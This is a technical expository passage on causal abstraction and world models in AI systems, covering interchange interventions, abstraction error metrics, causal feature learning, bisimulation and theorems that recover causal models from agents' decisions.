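| Pairs that match | p | q | Y | C from the network | C from the circuit |
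|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | XNOR(1, 1) = 1 |
| First only | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 0 | XNOR(1, 0) = 0 |
| Second only | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 | XNOR(0, 1) = 0 |
| Neither | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | XNOR(0, 0) = 1 |

This shows that the two models give the same answers, but an abstraction must also match under interventions on internal variables. Take the input (1, 0, 1, 1). In the circuit, B₁ = 0, B₂ = 1 and C = 0. In the network, the first two hidden units are 1 and 0, and Y is 0.01. The intervention do(B₁ = 1) changes C to 1. The matching intervention on the network sets the first two hidden units to (0, 0), their state whenever the first two inputs are equal. Then p = 0, Y = 0 and C = 1, as in the circuit. This is an interchange intervention, because it runs the network on one input while replacing part of its internal state with the state another input produces.

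The inputs can put each pair of hidden units into only three states: (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). An observer can set a pair to any of these or leave it alone, so there are four options for each pair. With 16 inputs and two pairs, that makes 16 × 4 × 4 = 256 combinations. In all of them p and q are each 0 or 1, so the four rows of the table cover every case.

The match would fail if the observer could also set a pair to (1, 1). The two units are equal, so a map that covered this state would make B₁ = 1, but p would be 2. If the second pair of inputs matches, Y is 2 − 1.98 = 0.02, so the network outputs 0 and the circuit outputs 1. If the second pair differs, the network outputs 1 and the circuit outputs 0. Beckers and Halpern require a map to cover every state of a cluster. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, allow it to leave some states out, which this example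 requires. As a result, the circuit can't be used to predict what the network does when someone forces it into a state it never reaches by itself.

The minus signs on the last two weights are essential. With +0.99 instead, Y is 1.98 when neither pair matches, and the network is wrong on 4 of the 16 inputs. Weights of zero would work just as well for inputs of 0 and 1, but the negative weights matter when differences vary in size. For example, if p = 3 and q = 1, and both pairs differ, the answer should be 1. But |p − q| is 2, and the network gets the right answer only by subtracting 0.99 × 4.

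Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues built the larger network from which this one derives. It compares triangles, squares and pentagons, each represented by two arbitrary numbers. There are 81 possible inputs, and 81³ = 531,441 ways to combine an input with internal states taken from two others. Their code verifies that the network matches the coarse model. They also show that three operations are enough to build any map of this kind. In the small network, these operations drop the second hidden row, merge the hidden units into pairs, and merge the states (1, 0) and (0, 1) into the single value "different".

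### Recoding before grouping

Grouping units works here because Geiger, Harding and Icard chose the weights by hand. Trained networks usually spread a variable over many units that also carry other variables, so an observer may have to recode the network's state before grouping its units.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues give an example in which two units store the inputs x₁ and x₂ in coordinates tilted by 20°. Changing the stored x₁ from 0 to 1 means adding about 0.94 to one unit and subtracting about 0.34 from the other. Neither unit represents x₁ alone, but rotating the coordinates back gives one variable for x₁ and another for x₂.

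The second circuit of Geiger, Harding and Icard, M\*, shows how strange a recoding can be. It has the same inputs and output as M, but different variables in between. D₁ is XNOR(A₁, A₂). D₂ works out the final answer from all four inputs in one step, and C copies D₂. So D₁ has no effect on the output. One can nevertheless recode M\* as M:

B₁ = D₁, B₂ = XNOR(D₁, D₂)

This resembles the recoding of digit and ink as digit and grue, and it has a similar effect on which interventions are simple. Suppose that all four inputs are 0, so every other variable in both circuits is 1. In M, do(B₁ = 0) leaves B₂ at 1 and changes C to 0. If one merely sets D₁ to 0 in M\*, C remains 1 and B₂, which is now XNOR(0, 1), changes to 0. To change B₁ alone, one has to replace two rules:

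| Intervention on M | New rule for D₁ in M\* | New rule for D₂ in M\* |
|---|---|---|
| do(B₁ = 1) | D₁ = 1 | D₂ = XNOR(A₃, A₄) |
| do(B₁ = 0) | D₁ = 0 | D₂ = 1 − XNOR(A₃, A₄) |

(Geiger, Harding and Icard give the first recipe as the one for B₁ = 0, but under their own recoding it makes B₁ equal to 1.)

Even these recipes assume that nobody has already intervened on B₂. If someone has set B₂ to 1, then setting B₁ to 1 should fix D₂ at 1 regardless of A₃ and A₄. The new rule therefore depends on the rules already in place. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues use the term interventional for an operation that derives new rules from existing ones in this way. They require interventionals that represent coarse interventions to combine as ordinary interventions do. Setting two different variables must give the same result in either order, and setting the same variable twice must leave only the second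 setting in force.

Geiger, Harding and Icard use recoding followed by grouping to define when a system implements an algorithm. They write both as causal models, and the system implements the algorithm if some permitted recoding of the system has the algorithm as a constructive abstraction. On this account, M\* implements M if the recoding above is permitted.

Many people would object that M\* never uses the comparison of the first pair to reach its answer, so it can't be running an algorithm that does. Geiger, Harding and Icard understand the intuition but keep the definition, because the recoding tells someone how to control M\* in terms of B₁ and B₂. They treat the objection as one about explanation. If a child solved the task the way M\* does, saying that the child compares each pair and then compares the results would be a poor guide to how the child would handle new kinds of objects.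 This seems a reasonable way to divide the question, but it makes a lot depend on which recodings one permits.

### Approximate abstraction

Real systems rarely match a simple model exactly, so researchers also need to measure how far apart the two are. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues do this by specifying a distance between coarse states, a probability for each intervention, and a way to summarize the distances, such as the average. The error is the summarized distance between τ(Run(L_i)) and Run(H_ω(i)).

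For example, suppose a fine model adds whole numbers, while a coarse one rounds each number down to a multiple of ten before adding. For 27 + 15, the fine model gives 42, which rounds down to 40, while the coarse model gives 20 + 10 = 30. The error is 10 whenever the last digits add up to 10 or more, and 0 otherwise. The last digits add up to 10 or more in 45 of the 100 possible pairs, so the average error is 4.5.

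How the errors are summarized across cases matters as much as the distance used to measure each one. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) uses the largest error, which is 10 in this example. The maximum reflects rare failures that an average can hide, but a single unimportant case can also determine it. The same paper shows that if the map groups variables into separate clusters, one can split an approximate abstraction into a slight alteration of the fine model, followed by an exact abstraction from the altered model to the coarse one. All the error then comes from the alteration.

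A common measure for neural networks is interchange-intervention accuracy, the share of interchange interventions after which the network's output matches the coarse model's prediction. If the XNOR network had +0.99 in place of −0.99, its interchange-intervention accuracy would be 75%, assuming that every input is equally likely. Its output would differ from the prediction exactly when the internal states indicated that both pairs differ.

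A coarse model that fits imperfectly can be a better explanation than one that fits exactly. Geiger, Harding and Icard imagine a network that follows the XNOR circuit except for one unequal pair, which it treats as equal. A more complicated circuit with this exception built in would fit perfectly, but then the network would be making no mistake, since it would be doing just what its algorithm requires. To say that the network misrepresents the pair, one has to prefer the simpler circuit even though it fits less well.

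The error also depends on the probabilities of the background conditions, which can change after a distribution shift. Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions*, note that recent methods for learning abstractions from data treat these probabilities as fixed and known. Their method instead minimizes the map's worst-case error over all distributions within a chosen distance of the observed one. This falls between exact transformation, which covers one distribution, and uniform transformation, which covers all of them. They prove limits on the worst-case error, and in their experiments the method was also more robust to mistakes in the assumed causal structure and in the intervention map. The guarantees apply only to shifts within the chosen distance, so users still have to judge how large a shift to expect.

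### Testing the measures themselves

Researchers have proposed many other ways to score a coarse model, but until recently it was unclear which ones could separate good models from bad. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) tested more than thirty on ten simulated systems for which the right coarse model was known. The systems included gas particles (with the gas laws as the coarse model), individual predators and prey (with the standard population equations), the transistors and logic gates of an old processor (the MOS 6502), and a transformer compiled from a short sorting program. For each system, they also constructed invalid versions by altering a model, the map or the conditions.

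Their own measure, the Causal Abstraction Error, closely follows the procedure at the start of this section. One version draws a random intervention on the coarse model, which may set several variables at once, and then draws a matching intervention on the fine model. It runs both models, converts the fine result into coarse terms, and averages the differences over many draws. Another version starts from interventions on the fine model. Both also include a faithfulness test, which sets the variables that the coarse model dropped to random values and raises the error if this changes the result.

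Measures based on causal abstraction separated valid from invalid models best. Scores based on matching observations, sensitivity to inputs or information content were much less reliable. Méloux and colleagues then constructed six subtle failures that ordinary observation would miss. The Causal Abstraction Error detected all six, but missed two without the faithfulness test. Interchange-intervention accuracy missed four, partly because it checks only the output and so can be perfect even when the intermediate variables disagree.

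These results support checking interventions over predictions, but they are weaker evidence for this measure because the same researchers designed both the measure and the six failures, and every coarse model in the benchmark was deterministic. The faithfulness test can also reject a good model. In the XNOR network, the second hidden row has no counterpart in the circuit, but it carries the signal to the output. Setting that row's first unit to 1 when both pairs match makes Y equal 1 and flips the answer. Geiger, Harding and Icard allow interventions only on units that the map covers, so this doesn't count against the circuit under their definition. An observer using the faithfulness test would need to distinguish dropped variables that should have no effect from those that are intermediate steps.

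About 30 interventions were enough to detect most of the invalid models, although the gas needed more. The number needed depends mainly on how rare the error is. In the sorting program, Méloux and colleagues tested a wrong model that failed only when the first item was the smallest. Detecting it 95% of the time took about 2.5 interventions per item in the list. If a coarse model is wrong in one case in a thousand, 30 random interventions have only about a 3% chance of including such a case.

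The Causal Abstraction Error is computed for a map chosen in advance, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that a sufficiently contrived map could still pass. This is a serious gap for neural networks because, if the map can recode variables without limits, almost any network that solves a task counts as implementing any algorithm for it.

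## Working out which distinctions a task gives a system reason to keep

An observer can narrow down the possible maps by working out, before looking inside a network, which variables it probably has. A system loses utility if it ignores a distinction that affects what it should do, and gains nothing from one that doesn't. The relevant evidence is the system's utility, its available actions, the variety of its training data and its capacity, meaning how much information it can store and process. For a household robot that lifts cups, the observer might proceed as follows:

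1. List the outcomes that affect the robot's utility, such as a broken cup.
2. For each action, list the conditions that change the probabilities of those outcomes. The firmness of the robot's grip matters if it can lift cups, but not if it can only photograph them.
3. Cross out conditions that never varied in training. If every cup was empty, the robot had no reason to represent coffee.
4. Estimate how much utility the robot would lose by ignoring each remaining condition. If its capacity is limited, it is most likely to lack the variables that cost least to ignore.

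The distinctions a system has reason to keep depend on the task. *Physical AI* (2026) points out that a logo may be irrelevant to whether a cup will spill but essential for identifying a chemical reagent.

### Merging states that have the same effect

Causal feature learning builds coarse variables by merging states that have the same effect under intervention. Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2014), in *Visual Causal Feature Learning*, developed it for images that influence behaviour. In their main example, a hidden coin puts a vertical bar in the image and also makes the behaviour more likely. A second coin adds a horizontal bar, which itself makes the behaviour more likely. Suppose the behaviour has a probability of 0.10 to begin with, the first coin adds 0.30 and the horizontal bar adds 0.50:

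| Bars in the image | Probability of the behaviour, from observation | Probability after someone edits the image to look this way |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Vertical only | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Horizontal only | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Both | 0.90 | 0.75 |

Editing the image doesn't change the hidden coin, so drawing a vertical bar doesn't affect the behaviour. Someone who only wants to predict the behaviour should distinguish all four kinds of image, while someone who wants to change it needs to know only whether there is a horizontal bar. Causal feature learning therefore merges the four kinds into two. For the same reason, it would merge the two kinds of medium total cholesterol only if they carried the same risk of heart disease.

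There are too many possible images to test each one, but Chalupka and colleagues proved that images with the same observed probability almost always have the same effect. One experiment for each observed probability is therefore enough, which here means four. The exceptions are numerical coincidences. For example, if the coin and the horizontal bar each added 0.40, images with only a vertical bar and images with only a horizontal bar would both have an observed probability of 0.50, but their effects would be 0.30 and 0.70.

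### Merging states that lead to the same choice

Kinney and Watson (2020), in *Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents*, argue that causal feature learning can merge too little or too much because it ignores what an agent wants. In their example, a person chooses between smoking Marlboros, smoking another brand and not smoking. The two kinds of cigarette have almost the same effect on lifespan, but causal feature learning keeps them separate because the lifespan probabilities aren't exactly equal. But it merges dying before 50 with living past 90, because the two outcomes happen to be equally likely under each option (2.6% each for Marlboros, 2.4% for other brands and 0.1% for not smoking).

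Their alternative uses the agent's utilities. It merges two options if both are best or if neither is, and it merges two outcomes if the agent values them equally whichever option it chose. In the example, the expected utilities are about 1,772 for Marlboros, 1,729 for other brands and 1,947 for not smoking, so the rule merges the two kinds of cigarette. It keeps early and late death apart. But it merges all the options that aren't the best, no matter how bad they are. If not smoking became impossible, someone with only the merged variable could not tell that Marlboros were the better of the two remaining options.

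Kinney and Watson also reanalysed 13,140 weeks of data on Pacific winds and sea temperatures, in which causal feature learning had found four wind patterns, including the westerly one that causes El Niño. They assumed an agent with a strong preference for sea temperatures near 26°C. For this agent, their method found only one distinct pattern, an extreme version of the westerly winds. This result may reveal the agent's interests and nothing new about the weather, though Kinney and Watson argue that scientific discovery always depends on goals. Either way, an observer trying to guess a particular system's variables needs to know its interests.

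### How a small loss of detail changes an action

Suppose the robot can leave a cup where it is, for a utility of 0, or lift it. A successful lift has a utility of 38, and dropping the cup has a utility of −62. Lifting therefore has an expected utility of 100p − 62, where p is the probability of success, so the robot should lift when p exceeds 0.62. Its grip can be loose, fair or firm. The probabilities below are those that result if the robot lifts.

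| Grip | Probability of success | Expected utility of lifting | Robot with all three states | Robot that merges fair and firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 0.10 | −52 | Leaves the cup | Leaves the cup |
| Fair | 0.60 | −2 | Leaves the cup | Lifts |
| Firm | 0.65 | +3 | Lifts | Lifts |

If fair and firm grips are equally common, the coarser robot estimates the probability of success for both as (0.60 + 0.65) / 2 = 0.625. This is just above the threshold, so the robot lifts in both states and loses 2 units each time the grip is fair. An observer who knew the robot's utilities and all three probabilities would still predict the wrong action for a fair grip if they assumed the robot had the finer variable.

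The coarser robot's behavior also depends on how common each grip is. If 70% of the merged cases were fair grips, the average would be 0.615, and a robot that updated its estimate would stop lifting in both states. The finer robot's actions would stay the same.

Merging the two most similar states, fair and firm, is therefore a mistake here, although their probabilities differ by only 0.05. A rule based on choice would keep them separate. It would merge loose with fair, whose probabilities differ by 0.50, because the robot should leave the cup in both states. Causal feature learning, applied exactly, would keep all three states apart.

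### Bisimulation and value equivalence

Many decisions unfold over several steps, so a distinction that doesn't matter now may matter later. One of the older tools for studying this problem in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from numerical rewards that follow its actions, is bisimulation, which comes from the theory of concurrent computer processes. Two states are bisimilar if every action brings the same immediate reward in both and the same probability of moving into each group of bisimilar states. To find these groups, one starts with all states in a single group and separates those with different rewards, then repeatedly separates states that differ in their probabilities of reaching the current groups until nothing changes. If the colour of a wall affects neither rewards nor movement, states that differ only in that colour end up in the same group.

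Exact bisimulation is fragile, because a tiny change in an estimated probability can split a group. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, replaced it with a distance between states:

d(s, s′) = the maximum over actions of [c₁ × difference in reward + c₂ × distance between the probabilities of the next states]

The constants c₁ and c₂ set how much rewards and next states count. Bisimilar states have a distance of zero, and one can merge any states within a chosen tolerance. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017) also studied approximate merging in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, since few situations are exactly alike. Ferns and colleagues proved limits on how much the best achievable value can differ between nearby states. But a small loss of value can still come with a different action. For example, a tolerance that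 merges fair and firm grips changes what the robot does, even though the robot loses at most 3 units per decision.

Some groupings preserve less than bisimulation does. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, by Walsh, Li and Littman, compares five kinds of grouping. If a grouping preserves the best action in each state and its value, a plan that is best for the grouped states is also best in the real environment. If it preserves only the best action, the plan may not be best there. Suppose the robot must first choose between two shelves. Cups on the first allow a firm grip, and cups on the second allow a very secure grip with a 0.90 chance of success. The robot should lift in both cases, so a grouping based only on the best action merges them. The two shelves then look equally good, although a lift is worth 3 units at the first and 28 at the second.

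Value equivalence applies a similar idea to the whole world model. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that an agent with limited capacity should use it to model what matters for planning. Planning methods often estimate a state's value by adding the immediate reward to the discounted value of the next state:

new value of s = expected [r + γ × v(next state)]

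Here r is the reward, v is the current estimate of each state's value, and γ is a discount for later rewards. A model is value equivalent to the environment for a given set of policies and value estimates if this calculation gives the same result with the model as with the environment for every policy and value estimate in the set.

A model can pass this test while being wrong about what happens. Suppose a cup pushed along a counter ends up equally often by the sink, worth 10, and at the edge, worth 0. A model in which the cup always stops in the middle, worth 5, gives the same expected value. Adding policies and value estimates to the test rules out more models, until only a perfect model remains.

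In *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021), a model only has to give the correct long-run value for each policy. Many models can meet this requirement even when it covers every policy, and planning with any of them is guaranteed to give a policy that is best in the real environment. These models can be arbitrarily wrong about features that affect no policy's value, such as the background of an image. If the requirement leaves out even one policy, the guarantee can fail, because that policy might be the only best one. The result is useful to an observer mainly as a minimum for what a model must preserve, since a planner needs these values but may not need much else.

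### What trained systems keep and discard

Recent research suggests that a system's training objective, as well as its utility, affects which distinctions it keeps. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (Kim, 2026) orders world models by what their internal states must preserve. Models that reconstruct every pixel are at one end, and models such as MuZero, a game-playing program that keeps mainly what it needs to estimate value, are towards the other. Kim notes that a state can be good enough for prediction without being good enough for control. A hairline crack in a cup barely affects the accuracy of a predicted video, but it should determine whether a robot fills the cup. Zhu also warns that a learned representation may keep features that are easy to predict and discard ones that planning needs.

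Irrelevant detail can also use up capacity, so *TaskSense* (2026) filters each image before it reaches the world model. But training a network to ignore such detail is harder than the theory suggests. In *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning*, Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025) compared seven methods across 370 combinations of simulated control task and distraction, such as videos playing behind a robot. They measured whether the networks gave similar internal states to observations that differed only in the distraction. Training a network to match distances like those of Ferns and colleagues helped somewhat, but training it to predict its own next internal state worked better. When random noise was thoroughly mixed with the relevant signals, every method did worse as the noise grew. A distinction's irrelevance to the task is therefore weak evidence that a network has discarded it.

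Board games give mixed evidence about how many distinctions networks keep. Vafa and colleagues tested networks trained on sequences of moves in Othello and other systems with hidden states. When they trained the networks further on new tasks, the networks often treated boards with the same legal next moves as alike. The original task required roughly this, since it scored only the next move. *From Tokens to States* (2026) cites experiments in which a linear function could read the whole Othello board from a network's internal activity with over 99% accuracy. Both findings can hold if the network encodes the full board but relies on a coarser version when it generalises.

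Variables are easier to inspect when a system writes them down. *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (2026) describes learned programs that replace an agent's long text history with a short list of facts. In a household task of finding and moving an object, the list included the agent's location, the places it had searched and what it was carrying. In a science task of classifying things, the program instead recorded objects and their locations. Hiding a group of facts significantly reduced success for seven of the eight groups, by up to 36.1 percentage points. These results fit the idea that tasks shape a system's variables, although the training method here was designed to produce compact ones.

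### Where the method fails

When two variables always coincide in training, the task gives a system reason to keep one of them but not to prefer either. If every heavy cup in training was red, a robot that tracked colour would have done as well as one that tracked weight. Such coincidences have led trained systems to take unwanted actions. Experiments on new cases can separate the two variables. Chalupka and colleagues trained a network to identify the horizontal bar, then used it to edit images so as to change the behaviour. At first, almost 40% of the edits failed. After twenty rounds of testing edited images and retraining on the results, about 6% failed.

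A network with spare capacity loses nothing by keeping distinctions that have no use in the task. It may also keep them because its training objective rewards reconstruction, or because it learned them for an earlier task. *From Tokens to States* argues that language models represent far more than their objective requires, citing a model that represents geographic locations. This claim is hard to establish, because almost any knowledge about the world can help to predict some piece of text. An observer can often argue that a system needs a variable, but can rarely show from the task alone that the system lacks one.

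A new task may need a distinction that the system has merged. Suppose the robot has merged loose and fair grips, and its owner switches to plastic cups, so the penalty for a drop falls to 38 units. The threshold falls to 0.5, and lifting with a fair grip is worth 7.6 units. If loose and fair grips are equally common, the robot's estimate for both is 0.35, so it leaves the cup even when its grip is fair. Training on more varied tasks reduces this risk, which fits Richens and Everitt's theorem about robust agents. Walsh and colleagues propose keeping every feature that matters in at least one training task, but note that this may not be enough if the training tasks are few or the new one is unusual.

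Some systems can add the missing variables later. *Learning Task-Sufficient World Models by Synergizing Agentic Exploration and Structured Modeling* (2026) describes a system that selects the smallest set of internal variables that predicts reward in each task, and lets the available set grow as new tasks arrive. Liang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *EXOPREDICATOR*, built a simulated robot that starts with a few yes-or-no facts about its surroundings and adds others if they improve its model enough to justify the extra complexity. In one example, its plan for filling a jug ended in a spill, and it then revised its model and found a plan that worked. An observer's list of the variables such a system uses can therefore go out of date after a single failure.

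## Inferring a system's causal model from its behaviour

A task gives a system reasons to keep some variables, but an observer who knows only the task can't tell whether the system kept them. The observer can learn more by watching how the system's choices change with its circumstances. If a robot lifts fewer cups once it knows that its gripper is oily, it probably has some information about how oil affects its grip. Several theorems extend this reasoning to show that an observer can recover a whole model of the environment from a capable agent's choices.

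The best-known early attempt is the good regulator theorem of 1970. Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby set out to show that anything that controls a system well must be a model of that system. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) points out that Conant and Ashby proved something much weaker. Under several strong assumptions, a regulator that makes its environment as predictable as possible must have a deterministic policy, meaning it always takes the same action in the same state. A regulator that takes the same action whatever the state also has a deterministic policy, and it could contain no information about the system.

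### What decisions under many shifts reveal

Richens and Everitt get a stronger result by requiring good decisions after many distribution shifts. Their agent observes some variables, makes one decision and receives a utility that depends on the decision and the environment. The observer knows the utility function and the list of environment variables, and sees which policy the agent adopts after each shift. The theorem makes two assumptions about the task:

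- The decision doesn't affect any environment variable that influences utility. Richens and Everitt call such tasks unmediated. Most forecasts and diagnoses are examples.
- No single policy is best for every set of probabilities the environment could have. Otherwise, the agent could do well without knowing anything about the environment.

For almost all tasks of this kind, the optimal policies under all mixtures of local interventions determine the causal graph and the probabilities for every ancestor of utility. A mixture applies one local intervention with some probability and another otherwise. The ancestors of utility are the variables that affect it directly or through other variables, including a symptom that matters only because it informs the decision. The policies give no information about variables that have no effect on utility.

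"Almost all" means that the exceptions have probability zero when the task's probabilities and utilities are drawn at random from a smooth distribution. In one exception, a variable affects how widely an outcome varies but not its average. If expected utility depends only on the average, changing the variable never changes the best decision, so its effect can't be inferred from the agent's policy.

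### Finding where the best decision flips

Richens and Everitt illustrate their method with a doctor who decides whether to prescribe a painkiller. Two diseases, X and Y, affect how much the painkiller helps, but the doctor can't observe either. Suppose that the utilities are as follows:

| Diseases present | Utility of prescribing minus utility of not prescribing |
|---|---|
| Neither | −4 |
| Y only | +1 |
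| X only | +3 |
| Both | +5 |

An observer wants to know how common Y would be if nobody had X. Shift A is do(X = 0). Its utility difference, Δ_A, is unknown because it depends on how many people would then have Y. Shift B is do(X = 0, Y = 1), which gives everyone Y without X, so its utility difference, Δ_B, is +1.

The observer now mixes the two shifts (in a thought experiment, since nobody should give patients a disease). Each patient undergoes A with probability q and B with probability 1 − q. The doctor knows q but not which shift a particular patient has undergone. The expected gain from prescribing is

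q × Δ_A + (1 − q) × Δ_B

When q is 0, the doctor should prescribe. Suppose that the doctor stops prescribing once q exceeds 0.25. The two decisions must be equally good at that point, so

0.25 × Δ_A + 0.75 × Δ_B = 0, and Δ_A / Δ_B = −0.75 / 0.25 = −3

Since Δ_B is +1, Δ_A is −3. If p is the probability of Y under shift A, then −4(1 − p) + p = −3, so p = 0.2. The flip gives only the ratio Δ_A/Δ_B = −3, so the observer needs the utility function to turn it into a probability.

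The same method works for do(X = 1). The observer can mix it with do(X = 0, Y = 0), whose utility difference is −4. If the decision flips at q = 0.5, the utility difference under do(X = 1) is +4. Then 3(1 − p) + 5p = 4, so p = 0.5. Giving everyone X raises the frequency of Y from 20% to 50%, so X causes Y. Two more flips would show whether setting Y changes the frequency of X.

For larger models, the proof starts with the direct causes of utility and works backwards. To find a variable's parents, the observer sets all the other variables and then changes them one at a time. The ones that alter the variable's probabilities when changed are its parents. If a variable has many values, a local intervention can keep one value and map all the others to a second value, which leaves only one unknown probability at each step.

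Real agents make mistakes, so they may flip too early or too late. If the doctor's regret can be as high as 0.1, the flip expected at 0.25 could occur anywhere from 0.225 to 0.275, and the estimate of p could be anywhere from about 0.11 to 0.27. Richens and Everitt proved that the errors in the recovered probabilities grow linearly with regret when regret is small. The observer may miss weak causal relations, but can avoid adding false ones by drawing an arrow only when the error ranges do not overlap. Conversely, Richens and Everitt proved that an agent with an approximately correct causal model can choose policies whose regret grows linearly with the model's errors.

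Richens and Everitt tested the method on 1,000 random environments, each with two hidden yes-or-no variables and an arrow from one to the other. They simulated an agent that chose at random whenever the worse decision was within its allowed regret. Even when the allowed regret was 30% of the difference in expected utility between the two decisions, the method found the right arrow in about 90% of environments, compared with 50% for guessing. This suggests that the method tolerates substantial regret. However, they simulated the agents from the true model, and the only structure the method had to infer was the direction of one arrow.

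The theorem also limits what an agent can learn from its training data. Suppose a classifier learns to predict labels from features, and the data fit "labels cause features" and "features cause labels" equally well. Then no training method can guarantee low regret under all shifts to the features and labels. If one could, we could infer from the trained agent's policies whether labels cause features or the reverse, but the data don't contain this information.

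### The theorist chooses the variables

The theorem recovers a causal model over variables that the theorist supplied. This is a serious limitation for an observer who wants to know which variables the system itself uses.

The deck of cards from earlier shows why. Printing every card in green is a local intervention if the variables are digit and ink, but not if they are digit and grue (a green 0 or a blue 1). Making every card grue without changing the digits is local only if the variables are digit and grue. A mixture of local interventions on the digit and the ink can reproduce the frequencies that result from making every card grue, but choosing the mixture requires already knowing how common each digit is.

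Suppose an agent responds optimally to all of these shifts, however they are described. An observer who uses the variables digit and ink will recover a graph with no arrows, while one who uses digit and grue will recover an arrow from digit to grue. Each graph correctly predicts the effects of the shifts that its own variables define. The agent's behaviour therefore doesn't show which description the agent uses, or whether it uses either.

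Richens and Everitt call the agent's policy "informationally equivalent" to a causal model, meaning that anyone who knows the policy for every shift can work out the model. The agent itself need not represent the model internally. A doctor who had memorised the flip points 0.25 and 0.5, with no concept of either disease, would respond to those two mixtures exactly as an expert would, so the observer would infer the same probabilities from both doctors. Memorising flip points becomes impractical as the number of variables grows, so a very robust agent may be more likely to rely on a compact model. But that argument depends on how networks learn, and the theorem makes no assumptions about this.

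Other limits concern the shifts and the tasks:

- **Very many shifts.** The full result requires good decisions under all mixtures of local interventions on all the environment variables, including hidden ones. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to fewer shifts would reveal part of the causal model.
- **Known shifts.** The agent knows which shift has occurred. This makes its task easier, so whatever knowledge it needs here it would also need for unknown shifts. But an observer who wants to use the method must have some way of telling the agent about each shift.
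- **Unmediated tasks.** The theorem leaves out most robots and game-playing programs, because their actions change the environment. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such tasks, since the assumption mainly simplifies the proofs.

### Agents that pursue many goals

Richens and colleagues study agents whose actions do change the environment's state, and vary the agent's goals while keeping the environment fixed. The environment has a finite number of states, all of which the agent can observe, and every state is reachable from every other. A goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. An agent with failure rate δ achieves each goal with a probability of at least (1 − δ) times the highest that any policy could give.

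The proof uses goals that force the agent to choose between two incompatible outcomes. For example, suppose a robot must push a sticky door ten times. Before it starts, it must predict whether the door will open "at most k times" or "more than k times", and it succeeds if its prediction is correct. If each push has a 70% chance of opening the door, the better choice is "more than k" for every k up to 6 and "at most k" from 7 onwards. An observer who sees only these choices can infer that the probability is around 0.7.

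Richens and colleagues proved that the policy determines an estimate of every transition probability P, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a particular next state. The error is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With a failure rate of 10% and a true probability of 0.5, this limit is about 0.11 for goals of depth 51 and 0.01 for goals of depth 5,001. Even an agent that often fails must therefore have an accurate model if it can pursue long enough goals. Rare events, including rare accidents, are an exception. For a transition with a probability of 0.001, the limit at depth 51 is about 0.007, which is larger than the probability itself, so the agent's competence doesn't show that it knows the transition can happen at all.

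The experiment used a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. At every goal depth tested, the trained agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The recovered model still had a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to pursue longer goals. Low average regret may therefore be enough to recover an accurate model in practice, at least in small environments.

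A myopic agent pursues only goals that its next action can achieve. Richens and colleagues proved that even an optimal myopic agent need not have learned the transition probabilities, and that no procedure can extract them from its policy. An agent needs a world model only when its goals take several steps. This also explains why the good regulator theorem is so weak, since a trivial policy can be good enough for immediate control.

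**Simultaneous variables.** A model of how actions change states can leave out causal relations within a state. Suppose a robot's state includes the temperature of some coffee and the amount of steam above it. The robot can plan for any goal if it knows the probabilities of each action's effects on the pair. Almost any set of these probabilities is compatible both with the temperature causing the steam and with the steam causing the temperature. The direction of causation matters if someone sets up a fan that blows the steam away. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

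The theorem recovers the true behaviour of the environment because it assumes that the agent succeeds in the real world. An observer who wants to predict the agent's mistakes would find the agent's own model, which may be false, more useful. Richens and colleagues show that the same procedure recovers this model if the agent's choices are nearly optimal according to it. An agent that plans badly may not meet this condition, so the procedure could underestimate what it knows. They caution that their proof shows that a policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses the model to plan.

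### Agents with incomplete observations

Most real agents can't observe everything that matters, so they have to remember past observations. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) extends these results to such agents. It also allows stochastic policies and requires low regret only on average over a set of tests.

Each test specifies a sequence of actions and a possible observation, such as opening a cupboard and seeing a cup. The agent bets on whether the observation will occur. If the true probability is 0.8, always betting "yes" succeeds 80% of the time. Betting "no" with probability w reduces that success rate by a fraction 0.75w, which is the agent's regret, so an agent with 3% regret makes the wrong bet only 4% of the time. An agent with low average regret must therefore make the right bet on most tests where the probability isn't close to 50%.

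The same reasoning shows what the agent must remember. Suppose a robot is looking at a closed cupboard. In one case it has seen someone put a cup inside, and the probability of finding one is 0.8. In the other it has seen someone take the cup out, and the probability is 0.2. If the robot's memory is the same in both cases, it must bet the same way on whether the cup is there, and its average regret on this test is at least 37.5%. If its regret is lower, its memory must differ between the two cases. This is one of the few results that let an observer infer an internal distinction from behaviour alone, although it doesn't show how the robot encodes the distinction.

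Simple bets reveal only whether a probability is above or below one half. Nayebi constructs two environments that have different probabilities but the same best bet on every test. To recover the probabilities, the observer can offer the agent a choice between betting on the observation and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. The chance at which the agent switches to the lottery shows its estimate. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and no regret, the typical error is at most 0.05.

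Even with this procedure, low regret does not generally reveal the environment's underlying states, because different hidden states can produce the same observations on every test. The results also do not identify counterfactuals, such as whether the cup would have broken if the robot had used its other hand on the same occasion. If two agents have vanishing regret on the same tests and remember no more than the tests require, they distinguish the same histories but can use different variables to do so. Other agents may also remember distinctions that no test requires.

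### Maps implicit in trained networks

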